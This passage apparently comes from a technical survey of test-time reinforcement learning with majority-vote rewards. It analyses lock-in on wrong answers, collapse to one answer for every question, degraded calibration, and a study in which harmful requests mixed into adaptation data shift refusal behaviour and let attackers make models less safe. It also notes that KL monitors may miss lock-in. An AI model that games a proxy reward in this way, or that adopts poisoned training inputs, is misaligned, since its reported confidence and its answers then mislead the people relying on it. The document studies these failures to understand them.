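The training settings may have made the damage worse. Lin and colleagues used 30 passes over MATH-500 and no KL penalty, whereas Zuo and colleagues used ten passes and raised the same Llama model's accuracy from the same starting point to 61.6%.

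If more than half of the responses to a question are right, its own votes alone also cannot cause degradation, because the right answer wins the vote and the reward favours it. A decline on such a question most likely comes from updates on other questions, which change the shared weights. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems erodes performance on easier ones. Hwang and colleagues saw a similar effect on multiple-choice questions, where training on 64 questions together overturned more of the initially leading answers than training on each question alone.

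### The extinction window

Lin and colleagues use the term "Correct-Answer Extinction Window" for the early part of a run, when the right answer still wins some votes or keeps a sizeable minority. The window lasts for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ends sooner on the two AIME sets.

They detect the end of the window from the *flip rate*, the fraction of questions whose majority answer changed from the previous step. If the majority answer changes on 25 of 83 AMC questions, the flip rate is 30%. Computing it requires only the model's own answers.

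The flip rate typically rises early in a run, while answers are competing, then collapses as each question settles on one answer. Pass@1 visibly declines only after that. During the early rise, the right answer still wins the vote on more than 31% of AMC questions for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On MATH-500, 41.1% of the model's responses are right while the flip rate is high, and 3.3% are right after it collapses. Pass@1 declines from a peak reached during the run, so it can still end above its starting value. On AMC, Llama finished at 31.3%, compared with 20.6% before training.

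The flip rate falls first because the vote is settled well before accuracy on the question reaches zero. Suppose a wrong answer has 60% of the probability and the right one has 30%. The right answer then wins a vote among 64 rollouts less than 1% of the time, so the majority answer hardly ever changes. But 30% of single responses are still right, and later updates have yet to remove them.

Lin and colleagues find that degraded questions rarely recover. This agrees with the runs of Hwang and colleagues, in which no answer that had reached 95% was overtaken. The outcome also seems to be settled quickly, since on about 70% of the degraded questions a wrong answer already held at least half of the votes in the early phase of training.

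One piece of evidence for the window is a plot by Lin and colleagues of how often the right answer wins the vote on questions that end up degraded or always wrong. For Llama on MATH-500, this rate starts near 58% and falls to almost zero. The fall follows almost entirely from how they chose the questions. Degraded questions, which by definition start with mostly right responses, make up about 60% of the group, and every question in the group ended badly. Any cause of decline would therefore produce a curve that starts near 60% and ends near zero, so the new information is when the decline happens.

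The flip rate also falls when the model settles on the right answer to a question, so a low rate shows that the model has settled but not whether its answer is correct. Lin and colleagues use the flip rate to time the interventions in their method, TTRL-Guard.

### Sharpening or learning

Lin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gains of TTRL are "largely an illusion of learning", because most of them come from sharpening the model's answers to questions it could already solve. Wilson and colleagues disagree, arguing that two results could not occur if each question simply converged to its first majority answer. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, the maj@64 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% before TTRL to 85.2% after it. In Wilson and colleagues' own runs, the majority answer to questions the model had not trained on became correct about three times as often as resampling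 would produce.

Sharpening and learning both raise pass@1, so an increase doesn't show which one occurred. Shen and colleagues' results on 370 MATH-500 questions show how far sharpening can go. Before training, only 21.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses were right, but it got at least one of 32 responses right on 330 of the questions (89%). TTRL raised pass@1 to 69.6% and the share of questions with at least one right response to 93%. About three quarters of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 15 of the 90 updates.

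Much of that early gain probably came from the model finishing its answers properly. A third of the untrained model's responses had no readable answer, compared with fewer than 2% after TTRL. Between updates 15 and 90, pass@1 rose by 11 points, but majority accuracy rose only from 81.9% to 83.2%. The later part of the run therefore looks like sharpening, with the accuracy of single responses catching up with that of the majority.

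Majority accuracy is a better test because pure sharpening doesn't change it. It rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, so the majority answer was right on 94 more questions, far too many to explain by luck in close votes. Some of the gain could still come from better formatting, since a right answer can lose the vote if many of the responses heading for it never finish. Recall could also contribute, since Wu and colleagues found that this model had memorized many of the benchmark's problems. The model had also trained on the questions used to test it.

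Majority accuracy fell slightly in the TRUER experiment on AMC, and Shafayat and colleagues found a limited gain in maj@32 from the same starting model that Zuo and colleagues used. The increase on MATH-500 is evidence that majority answers can improve, but its size depends on the model and the benchmark.

Questions held out of training never earn a reward, so rewards on those questions can't explain changes in their answers. On the hardest held-out problems, Wilson and colleagues' training run corrected about eight more wrong majority answers than resampling alone would have, and those extra corrections must come from training on other problems.

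A model can make such gains without learning mathematics from correct labels. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 questions for which almost none of the majority answers were right, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still improved. In the entropy runs on single problems, making the model more confident in a wrong answer could similarly improve results on unseen problems. These results suggest that training brings out a general alignment between confidence and correctness rather than knowledge specific to a problem. Better habits, such as finishing each derivation, would also carry over to new questions.

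Lin and colleagues' categories can identify questions that get worse, but they do a poor job of separating sharpening from learning. Suppose 20% of the responses to a question are right at the start and all of them are right at the end. If the other 80% were scattered over many wrong answers, the right answer was already the most common, and the run only sharpened it. If 50% of the responses agreed on one wrong answer, the run replaced the most common answer with the right one. Both cases count as "marginal stable".

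The two sides of the disagreement also study different units, with Lin and colleagues looking at individual questions and Wilson and colleagues at how a batch of questions changes shared weights. Training on a batch can improve the model while locking in wrong answers to some of its questions. A run on one question has no other questions to learn from. The direct evidence that such a run can do more than sharpen is that the greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two of 25 problems.

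## Collapse to the same answer for every question

In *uniform-answer collapse*, the model gives the same final answer to every question. A model that has locked in on one question always gives that question the same answer, but it can still answer other questions differently. Both states earn the full majority-vote reward because the vote compares only rollouts for the same question.

Suppose a training set has 100 questions, two of which have the correct answer 1. The table compares three states that training could reach. Reward accuracy, as before, is the share of rollouts that are rewarded correctly.

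| Final state | Average reward | Accuracy | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| One fixed answer per question, right on 60 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| The answer 1 to every question | 1 | 2% | 2% |

An operator without the correct answers can't tell the first two states apart. The third is easier to spot, because unrelated questions should rarely share an answer.

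### The DAPO run

Shafayat and colleagues saw this failure when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 17,398 DAPO problems with a majority-vote reward. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which were not in the training set. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did when the reward was based on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving slowly. At 16 questions per step, the decline began after about 6,400 to 9,600 questions, during the first pass over the data.

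When accuracy fell, the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model both rose suddenly. The weak KL penalty did not prevent this.

After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every prompt. For example, the correct answer to "How many positive perfect squares less than 2023 are divisible by 5?" is 8. The untrained model starts a sensible derivation, but the collapsed model writes the word "espionage" and gives the answer 1. Its responses to other questions are similar fragments followed by the same answer. The vote depends only on the final answer, so it does not penalize unreadable text in the rest of the response.

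Collapse took longer on easier data. On the 12,000 MATH problems, it appeared only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. Training on 919 AIME problems stayed stable for ten passes, but that is only about 570 steps, roughly when accuracy on DAPO peaked, so the run may have been too short to collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model from a newer family. It also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH, with mixed results on AIME.

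### Correct reasoning followed by the answer 0

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw a different form of this failure in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained several models on 1,024 questions each, using a vote among 16 responses. On physics, chemistry and biology questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. At 64 questions per step, it had gone through the set about 31 times by then, so collapse doesn't require new questions throughout training.

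They print two of this model's responses from step 846. The first problem is to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration with 100 g of water. The model correctly calculates that this takes 68.4 g of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. The second is to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against a resistance of $k$ times its speed. The model derives the correct speed, $\tau_0/k$, and again answers 0. Both responses earned a reward of 1 because all the other responses also ended in 0.

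In these samples, the collapse affects only the last step. The right answer still appears in the derivation, but a program that extracts the final answer would miss it. Further training on the vote can't repair this, because once every rollout gives 0 as its final answer, every advantage is zero.

The vote worked reliably only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pre-training on mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward on the science questions jumped sharply, and then its test performance dropped. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose.

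### How one answer can spread

Under the convergence theorem of He and colleagues, the model settles on its first majority answer to each question, so the theorem alone does not predict this collapse. If 40% of single responses and 50% of majority answers were right at the start, single-response accuracy would rise to 50% and stay there. Accuracy can fall to almost zero only if majority answers change during training, and the theorem assumes they don't.

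Shafayat and colleagues explain that giving the same answer to every question earns the highest possible reward under the vote. They expect training to lead to this behavior when it is easier than learning to solve the problems. But a separate fixed answer for each question would earn the same reward, so their argument doesn't explain why the model ends up with one answer for all of them.

A likely reason is that all the questions share the same weights. Suppose the model ends 10% of its rollouts with the answer 1, regardless of the question, which gives 1 about 3 votes out of 32. On an easy question where 25 rollouts answer 72, 72 wins the vote and the update makes 1 less likely. On a hard question where no other answer gets more than two votes, 1 wins and becomes more likely.

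Updates that favour 1 all raise the probability of the same token at the end of the response, so they add up across questions. According to Wilson, Huang and Huang, a large batch does not cancel this kind of shared error. Updates that favour other wrong answers that win votes have little in common, because those answers are specific to their questions. As 1 becomes more common, it can also win votes on moderately difficult questions.

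None of these researchers measured this process directly, but it fits the hypothesis of Shafayat and colleagues that collapse comes sooner on harder data, where more questions lack a clear majority answer to keep 1 from winning.

### Rise and fall across rewards and settings

He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, usually with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. Early on, training on the vote matched or beat training on correct answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. After that, the vote share kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

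They then varied four settings for the vote and for the four confidence rewards described earlier. These were the results for the vote:

| Setting | Values | Effect on training with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | Unstable label accuracy at 0.6 and 0.8; at 1.2, stable for longer but with a lower peak |
| Mini-batch size | 1 to 64 | Collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 |
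| KL coefficient | 0 or 0.005 | The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training noisier |
| Rollouts per question | 4 to 32 | Collapse within 180 steps at 32 and within 220 at 16; stable for the whole pass at 4 and 8 |

The mini-batch is the number of questions used for each weight update. With a mini-batch of 1, the algorithm makes many updates using rollouts and rewards from an earlier version of the model. With a mini-batch of 64, it makes one update and then samples again.

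More rollouts lead to faster collapse, even though they make the vote less noisy. He and colleagues explain that a larger vote gives a more confident majority, which each update amplifies by $e^{1/b}$. That factor doesn't depend on the number of rollouts, so the explanation is incomplete.

Token entropy, average log-probability and raw probability responded to mini-batch size and the number of rollouts in much the same way, though they took longer to collapse at a temperature of 1.2. Self-certainty was again the exception and stayed stable in most of these runs.

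He et al. conclude that the rise-then-fall pattern is universal and that settings affect only the timing of collapse. They report that even the most stable settings collapse at roughly 1,000 steps. But most of their runs lasted only one pass over the data, about 270 steps, and some showed no collapse in that time. Longer runs support their conclusion about self-certainty. Rahman et al. found that self-certainty led to collapse in every combination of model and subject they tried, after about 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics.

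### The Model Collapse Step

If all runs collapse eventually, how long a model takes to collapse might be informative about the model. He and colleagues define the *Model Collapse Step* as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during training on the majority vote.

The threshold works because reward accuracy distinguishes the two kinds of failure. When the model settles on a separate answer for each question, reward accuracy equals the share of questions where that answer is right. It approaches zero only when almost every answer is wrong, as happens when the model gives the same answer to every question.

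They measured this step for seven models and compared it with how much each model gained on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with correct answers. They also tried an indicator that requires no training, the chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts minus the chance of a right answer in a single attempt. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from correct answers | Gain from 256 attempts |
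|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Models that collapsed later also gained more from correct answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the indicator without training. The difference is small given that there are only seven models.

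Measuring the Model Collapse Step as He and colleagues define it requires correct answers, although they say it does not. Their definition uses reward accuracy, which compares the vote's rewards with those from correct answers. A sudden jump in vote share might serve as a substitute, though they did not define the step that way.

The step at which a model collapses also depends on the settings. Settings that made models collapse faster mostly preserved their ranking and used about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training all seven models on correct answers. But in a separate experiment with tuned settings, the order of two models reversed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable while Qwen2.5-1.5B reached full agreement by step 180, although in the table Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapses 61 steps earlier.

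Larger models did not consistently last longer or shorter than smaller ones. He and colleagues report that smaller models were more stable; for example, Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base. But in the table, Qwen3-8B-Base lasted 103 steps longer than Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

A model's training before the reinforcement learning seems to matter more than its size. Rahman and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. This model improved on held-out mathematics when they trained it on the majority vote, while the standard instruction-tuned version either did not improve or got worse. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't help, so the model apparently needed examples of reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge.

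### Why small test sets escape

To test whether a small set of training questions protects a model from collapse, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO. Every run had 600 steps of 32 questions, so models trained on smaller subsets saw each question more often.

| Questions in the set | Times the model saw each question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
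| 512 | About 37 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | About 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | About 2 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | About 1 | Collapse |

They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. The set of 32 never led to collapse, and the set of 512 always did. They didn't test sizes between 128 and 512, and the boundary could differ for other models or harder questions.

A training run on 40 AMC questions stayed stable for 600 steps and improved accuracy on AMC and AIME 2024. He et al. therefore describe test-time training as a safe use of these rewards.

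Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set such as AIME 2024, the rollouts soon agree on the answer to each question, which leaves training nothing to change. Accuracy there remained high. On a large set, the rollouts still disagree on some questions, so the updates continue.

He and colleagues instead propose that a model trained on a small set of questions overfits to them without changing how it answers others. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half of what it was with 512 questions.

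These explanations overlap because the KL divergence also stops growing when the updates stop, so the low divergence may be a result of saturation rather than a separate safeguard. They make different predictions for confidence rewards, which keep changing the weights after all the answers agree. Saturation would not protect a small test set in that case. The data-size experiment used only the vote, so it did not test this.

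Timing may also matter. With 32 questions, each batch contains the whole set, so the model can learn a separate answer for each question before any one answer spreads to all of them. With 512, each question comes up once every 16 steps on average, and updates from other questions can change the model's answers to it in between. Difficulty also matters. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in three passes over the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, where the average reward quickly settled around 0.9.

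MATH-500 is close to the dataset size at which training always collapsed in the experiment by He and colleagues. Zuo and colleagues trained on it for only ten passes, or 5,000 question visits, compared with 19,200 in that experiment. Their good results may therefore depend on stopping early. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and numbers of rollouts.

A model can avoid giving the same answer to every question and still settle on wrong answers. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 questions whose majority answers were almost all wrong. The vote share kept rising, and after 100 steps none of the majority answers were right. The model did not collapse to a single answer for all the questions, but it had learned a wrong answer to almost every one. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this on AMC with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The model still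 solved some of the problems that the initial majority had solved, and it solved some new ones. It lost the correct solution to others, which they attribute to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

### Effects on other tasks

Training on mathematics changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B-Base outside mathematics after training it on the MATH collection. LiveCode tests programming, CRUX tests reasoning about what a program does, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro is the academic test that Hwang and colleagues used. Scores are in percent.

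| Test | Before training | After the majority vote | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCode | 23.4 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| CRUX | 54.8 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 50.9 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.9 | 56.9 | 57.1 |

Training on the vote improved all four scores almost as much as training on correct answers did. This model's mathematics scores showed that it had not collapsed.

Because the model uses the same weights for every question, a collapse also lowers its accuracy on questions it did not train on. In the DAPO run, accuracy on the three held-out competitions peaked at nearly the same step and then fell together. All three are math competitions, so they do not measure the effect on programming or instruction-following. But a model that responds to every prompt with a few unrelated words and the number 1 would probably fail at those tasks too.

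### A long stream of questions

A stream of questions would lack the protection that small test sets have, because the model would rarely see a question often enough to settle on a separate answer for it. The changes that carry over from one update to the next are mostly those that apply across questions, including better habits but also any answer that wins votes on many of them.

Single passes over large datasets resemble such a stream, because every question is new when it arrives. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO began to fall during a single pass. He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for one pass on four datasets of different sizes. On the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, the vote share rose while accuracy fell. Training on 8,000 MATH problems or the 17,000 DAPO problems stayed stable or was still improving when the pass ended. The smaller datasets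 also meant fewer training steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more questions from that of longer training.

Real questions would be more varied than these mathematics problems, which might make the model less likely to give the same answer to all of them. But in the science run by Rahman and colleagues, the model answered 0 both to a question about a mass and to one that called for a formula, which casts some doubt on this. Collapse might also be slower on a stream of questions if the operator used a lower learning rate or updated the weights less often.

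The operator could look for collapse by counting how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions. An increase in vote share is harder to interpret, because it could also mean the questions have become easier. Restoring the deployed weights after every question would stop one answer from spreading, but the model would lose what it had learned from earlier questions.

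## What agreement shows after it has been rewarded

Before training, a model's vote share on a question is partial evidence of whether its majority answer is right. An operator without correct answers can use it to *abstain*, or withhold the answers on which the rollouts disagree. Training on the vote removes most of that disagreement. Shafayat and colleagues read a model's outputs after test-time training on AIME 2024 and found that it gave the same response nearly every time it attempted a given problem, although its accuracy had held up. Wang, Wang and colleagues found almost total agreement on AIME 2025 in a model whose accuracy had fallen to zero.

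### Abstaining before and after training

Suppose a model answers question A correctly 60% of the time. On question B, it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 25% of the time, with the rest scattered across other answers. The operator samples 64 rollouts per question and returns the most common answer only if at least 32 agree. Before training, this rule returns the right answer to A about 96% of the time and the leading wrong answer to B about 7% of the time.

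Now suppose the model trains on each question separately, with the idealized update described earlier, in which each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/b}$. With $b = 1$, the two questions soon look alike:

| Round | Share of the right majority on A | Share of the wrong majority on B | Expected dissenters among 64, A | Expected dissenters among 64, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
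| Start | 60.0% | 40.0% | 25.6 | 38.4 |
| 1 | 80.3% | 64.4% | 12.6 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 96.8% | 93.1% | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

After six rounds, the rule returns both the right answer to A and the wrong answer to B every time. Requiring all 64 rollouts to agree barely helps, because the rule still returns the wrong answer 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the right one.

In this idealized case the signal remains, because the odds of A's majority answer stay 2.25 times those of B's in every round. But it becomes much harder to detect. By a rough normal approximation, telling the two questions apart reliably takes about 100 rollouts each before training and about 10,000 after six rounds. In a real run, questions receive different amounts of training and affect each other through the shared weights, so even their ordering can change. Combining the same rollouts in other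 ways doesn't recover the signal. Mehrish and Vascon compare several such rules and note that they become equivalent when the rollouts are nearly unanimous.

Meanwhile, the accuracy of single responses, averaged over the two questions, rises from 42.5% to 50%. A benchmark would record this as an improvement.

The operator could save the vote shares from the first pass, when the model still had its deployed weights, and use them to decide when to abstain. This needs no extra sampling. But the saved share measures support for the first majority answer, so if training replaces that answer, the share is a poor guide to the new answer.

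### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest proxy value also picks a large error. Plain voting already has this problem, because the winner among eight rollouts leads partly by luck and its vote share tends to overstate its probability. The regressional variant therefore explains why some of the first majority answers are wrong, but not why vote share stops being informative.

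The causal variant explains that better. In this variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy directly may not change the goal. A model that can solve a question tends to answer it correctly and to give the same answer each time. Training raises the agreement itself, much as setting the kitchen clock by the hall clock makes them agree whether or not the hall clock is right. The result on question B is lock-in, where agreement rises from 40% to nearly 100% but the answer stays wrong. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since Wilson and colleagues found that rewarding agreement on some questions can improve the answers to others.

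Uniform-answer collapse is the clearest case of the extremal variant, in which a correlation that holds under ordinary conditions breaks down in the unusual states that strong optimization reaches. Agreement predicted correctness when the rollouts were attempts to solve the question. In Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model, the rollouts were unrelated words followed by the answer 1, and the KL divergence from the original model had jumped.

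Lock-in requires no such extreme. Under the convergence theorem of He and colleagues, the final policy is the original one restricted to responses that end in the majority answer. If that answer started with probability $p$, the KL divergence from the original policy is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

for the whole response. That is 0.51 for question A and 0.92 for question B. Spread over a response of 500 tokens, even the larger figure is less than 0.002 per token. A monitor that watches for a large divergence would catch a collapse but could easily miss a wrong answer becoming fixed.

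The adversarial variant requires another agent, with its own goals, that exploits the proxy. The policy gradient can produce the collapse without such an agent, although Shafayat and colleagues call it "reward hacking", which may suggest one. The variant does apply when an outsider can choose some of the questions the model trains on.

### A fixed reward model and a moving vote

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from a setting where the proxy stays still. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

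$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each reward model. The peak lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their peak came later and was higher.

In that setting, a given response earns the same score throughout training. The reward model has flaws, but they stay where they are, and researchers can collect new labels to measure them. The majority vote gives a different kind of reward:

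$$r_\pi(x, y) = \mathbb{1}\!\left[\text{answer}(y) = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid x)\right]$$

The reward depends on the policy $\pi$, so an update can change both. Training also doesn't have to reach a part of the output space where the reward is flawed, because the most common answer already earns the maximum reward, whether or not it is correct.

Early stopping also works differently. With a fixed reward model, stopping near the peak keeps most of the gain. On a single question whose majority answer never changes, the right answer's probability either rises or falls from the first update, so there is no peak. Average accuracy rises and then falls because it mixes such questions and because one answer later spreads across them. Stopping early can prevent that spread, but for question B it is better not to train at all.

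Shafayat and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They collected majority answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training it, then trained it against these fixed labels instead of voting again at each step. Training was considerably more stable, and performance was comparable. They conclude that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can add instability. Fixed labels keep the reward from changing with the policy, but they don't correct answers that were wrong at the start. Too much training can also still cause failure when the reward is fixed, since accuracy fell to zero when He and colleagues applied 1,024 updates to one set of rewards.

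### Measurements of calibration

A model is *calibrated* if answers given with, say, 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Responses are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of responses in the bin. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

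In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in models that some of them had earlier trained for *Co-rewarding* on about 14,000 problems from DAPO. Each model's reward was the vote, token entropy or self-certainty. A response's confidence is the average probability of its tokens. Each cell gives accuracy and then average confidence, in percent.

| Benchmark and training reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
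|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, before training | 58.8 / 93.5 | 60.6 / 91.1 | 35.2 / 86.6 |
| MATH-500, majority vote | 72.6 / 95.6 | 78.2 / 96.2 | 42.0 / 89.0 |
| MATH-500, token entropy | 77.2 / 97.8 | 79.0 / 96.7 | 31.0 / 89.9 |
| MATH-500, self-certainty | 61.6 / 95.8 | 83.2 / 96.4 | 47.0 / 89.8 |
| AIME 2024, before training | 10.0 / 92.6 | 13.8 / 91.1 | 6.7 / 83.2 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote | 9.6 / 92.7 | 12.1 / 94.3 | 7.5 / 85.6 |
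| AIME 2024, token entropy | 14.6 / 97.8 | 14.2 / 96.0 | 5.0 / 86.5 |
| AIME 2024, self-certainty | 7.5 / 95.2 | 20.0 / 95.0 | 6.7 / 87.4 |

Confidence rose in all 18 comparisons with the untrained model. On MATH-500, calibration error still fell in eight of nine cases because accuracy rose more than confidence. On AIME 2024, accuracy hardly changed, and calibration error rose in eight of nine cases. Training on agreement or confidence therefore made the models look better calibrated on questions they could learn to answer and worse on those they couldn't.

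The evidence has two weaknesses. The models trained on a large separate dataset rather than at test time. Average token probability is also a poor measure of confidence, since it was above 90% for untrained Qwen models that solved about one AIME problem in ten.

Another experiment in *TTCL* is closer to adaptation at inference time. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B stated a confidence with each answer, and Zhang and colleagues used the majority answer as the training target for both. They measured how well the stated confidence separated right responses from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right response has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.7%, but AUROC fell from 0.652 to 0.574. Across two mathematics tests and two sets of factual questions, AUROC fell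 after training in six of eight cases. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B on the two mathematics tests.

Training a model to report its own vote share doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues tried a reward of $-(c - q)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $q$ is the current vote share of the response's answer. They show four AIME 2024 questions on which Qwen3-4B's rollouts increasingly agreed on a wrong answer while the stated confidence rose towards 100%. The stated confidence followed the vote share as intended, but the vote share no longer indicated whether the answer was correct.

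Some of this overconfidence comes from reinforcement learning in general. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct answers raised the token probabilities of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that this follows from the objective, because any optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct response. This is too strong, because a policy that spreads its probability over many correct responses earns the same reward, so the objective permits extreme confidence but doesn't require it. On the training questions, near-total agreement on a rewarded answer means that the answer is right if the rewards came from correct labels, but only that it won the vote if they came from a majority vote.

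### When the lost signal is an acceptable price

If most initial majority answers are right, sharpening makes single responses more likely to be right, and the operator may not need the ability to abstain. Mehrish and Vascon report that majority-vote training raised accuracy by 20.4 points on average over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and lowered it in only two. Some of their figures for untrained models are implausibly low, so the true average gain is probably smaller, but the direction is consistent. They compare against single responses from the untrained model, which is a weaker alternative than voting and abstaining without training.

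Whether training beats that alternative depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. Suppose the untrained model's vote share allowed perfect abstention, so that the operator returned every right majority answer and no wrong one, and suppose the trained model's vote share allowed none. Both assumptions favour leaving the model untrained. If the majority is right on a fraction $m_0$ of questions before training and $m_1$ after, training is the better choice when

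$$m_1 - (1 - m_1)\,c > m_0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c < \frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_1}$$

In Zuo and colleagues' MATH-500 result, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. With these figures, training beats perfect abstention unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1.27 times the value of a right one. On AIME 2024, the same model's first majority answer was right on 37% of questions, and later majority answers were rarely right on more than 50%. If the final figure is 50%, training is better only if the penalty is less than about 0.27 times the value of a right answer. For questions A and B together, $m_0$ and $m_1$ are both one half, so training never beats perfect abstention.

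Abstention based on real vote shares is imperfect, so the true thresholds are higher. The calculation also leaves out the fact that, after training, a single response can replace a vote among 64. This benefit may matter to someone answering the same kind of question many times.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), drawing on work by Agarwal and colleagues, gives two conditions under which entropy rewards are informative. The model must already give good solutions useful probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. The survey adds that optimization can weaken this correlation over time, so a check before training doesn't guarantee that the reward will stay informative. Even that check would require some labelled questions of the same kind.

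### Amplified refusals and compliance

Voting also rewards habits unrelated to mathematics. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone adds harmful requests to the data a model adapts on, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. They ran TTRL for 250 steps on AMC problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

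Training on the mathematics problems alone left the models' safety largely unchanged. When the data included harmful requests, the vote generally strengthened the behaviour that was already dominant. The Qwen model refused more often where it had tended to refuse, and where a model usually complied, it continued to do so or complied slightly more. Khattar and colleagues also showed that an attacker who deliberately designs the inputs can make both models markedly less safe.

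They attribute the stronger effect on refusals to how the program extracts answers. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, so the program counts them as one answer and the vote is decisive, while harmful responses differ in wording and split their votes. The difference thus results from how answers are matched, and another extraction rule could weaken or reverse it.

Mathematical accuracy fell in both cases. After TTRL on AMC alone, the Qwen model scored 37.7%, but with harmful requests mixed in it scored between 29.6% and 35.5%, depending on the set of requests. The Llama model fell from 10.8% to between 0% and 5.7%. Khattar and colleagues call this a "reasoning tax". They didn't run a control with harmless requests that have no short final answer, so the loss may come partly from using votes on text that voting can't score. The Llama model's 10.8% after training on AMC alone is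 also low for its size, which makes the further drop harder to interpret.

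## Corrections that use only the model's own outputs

Uniform-answer collapse and lock-in on wrong answers both come from training on unchecked votes. Several groups have tried to prevent them without an outside checker. Some stop training early or restrict the training data. Others weaken the updates on questions whose votes look unreliable, or choose a pseudo-label other than the vote's winner.

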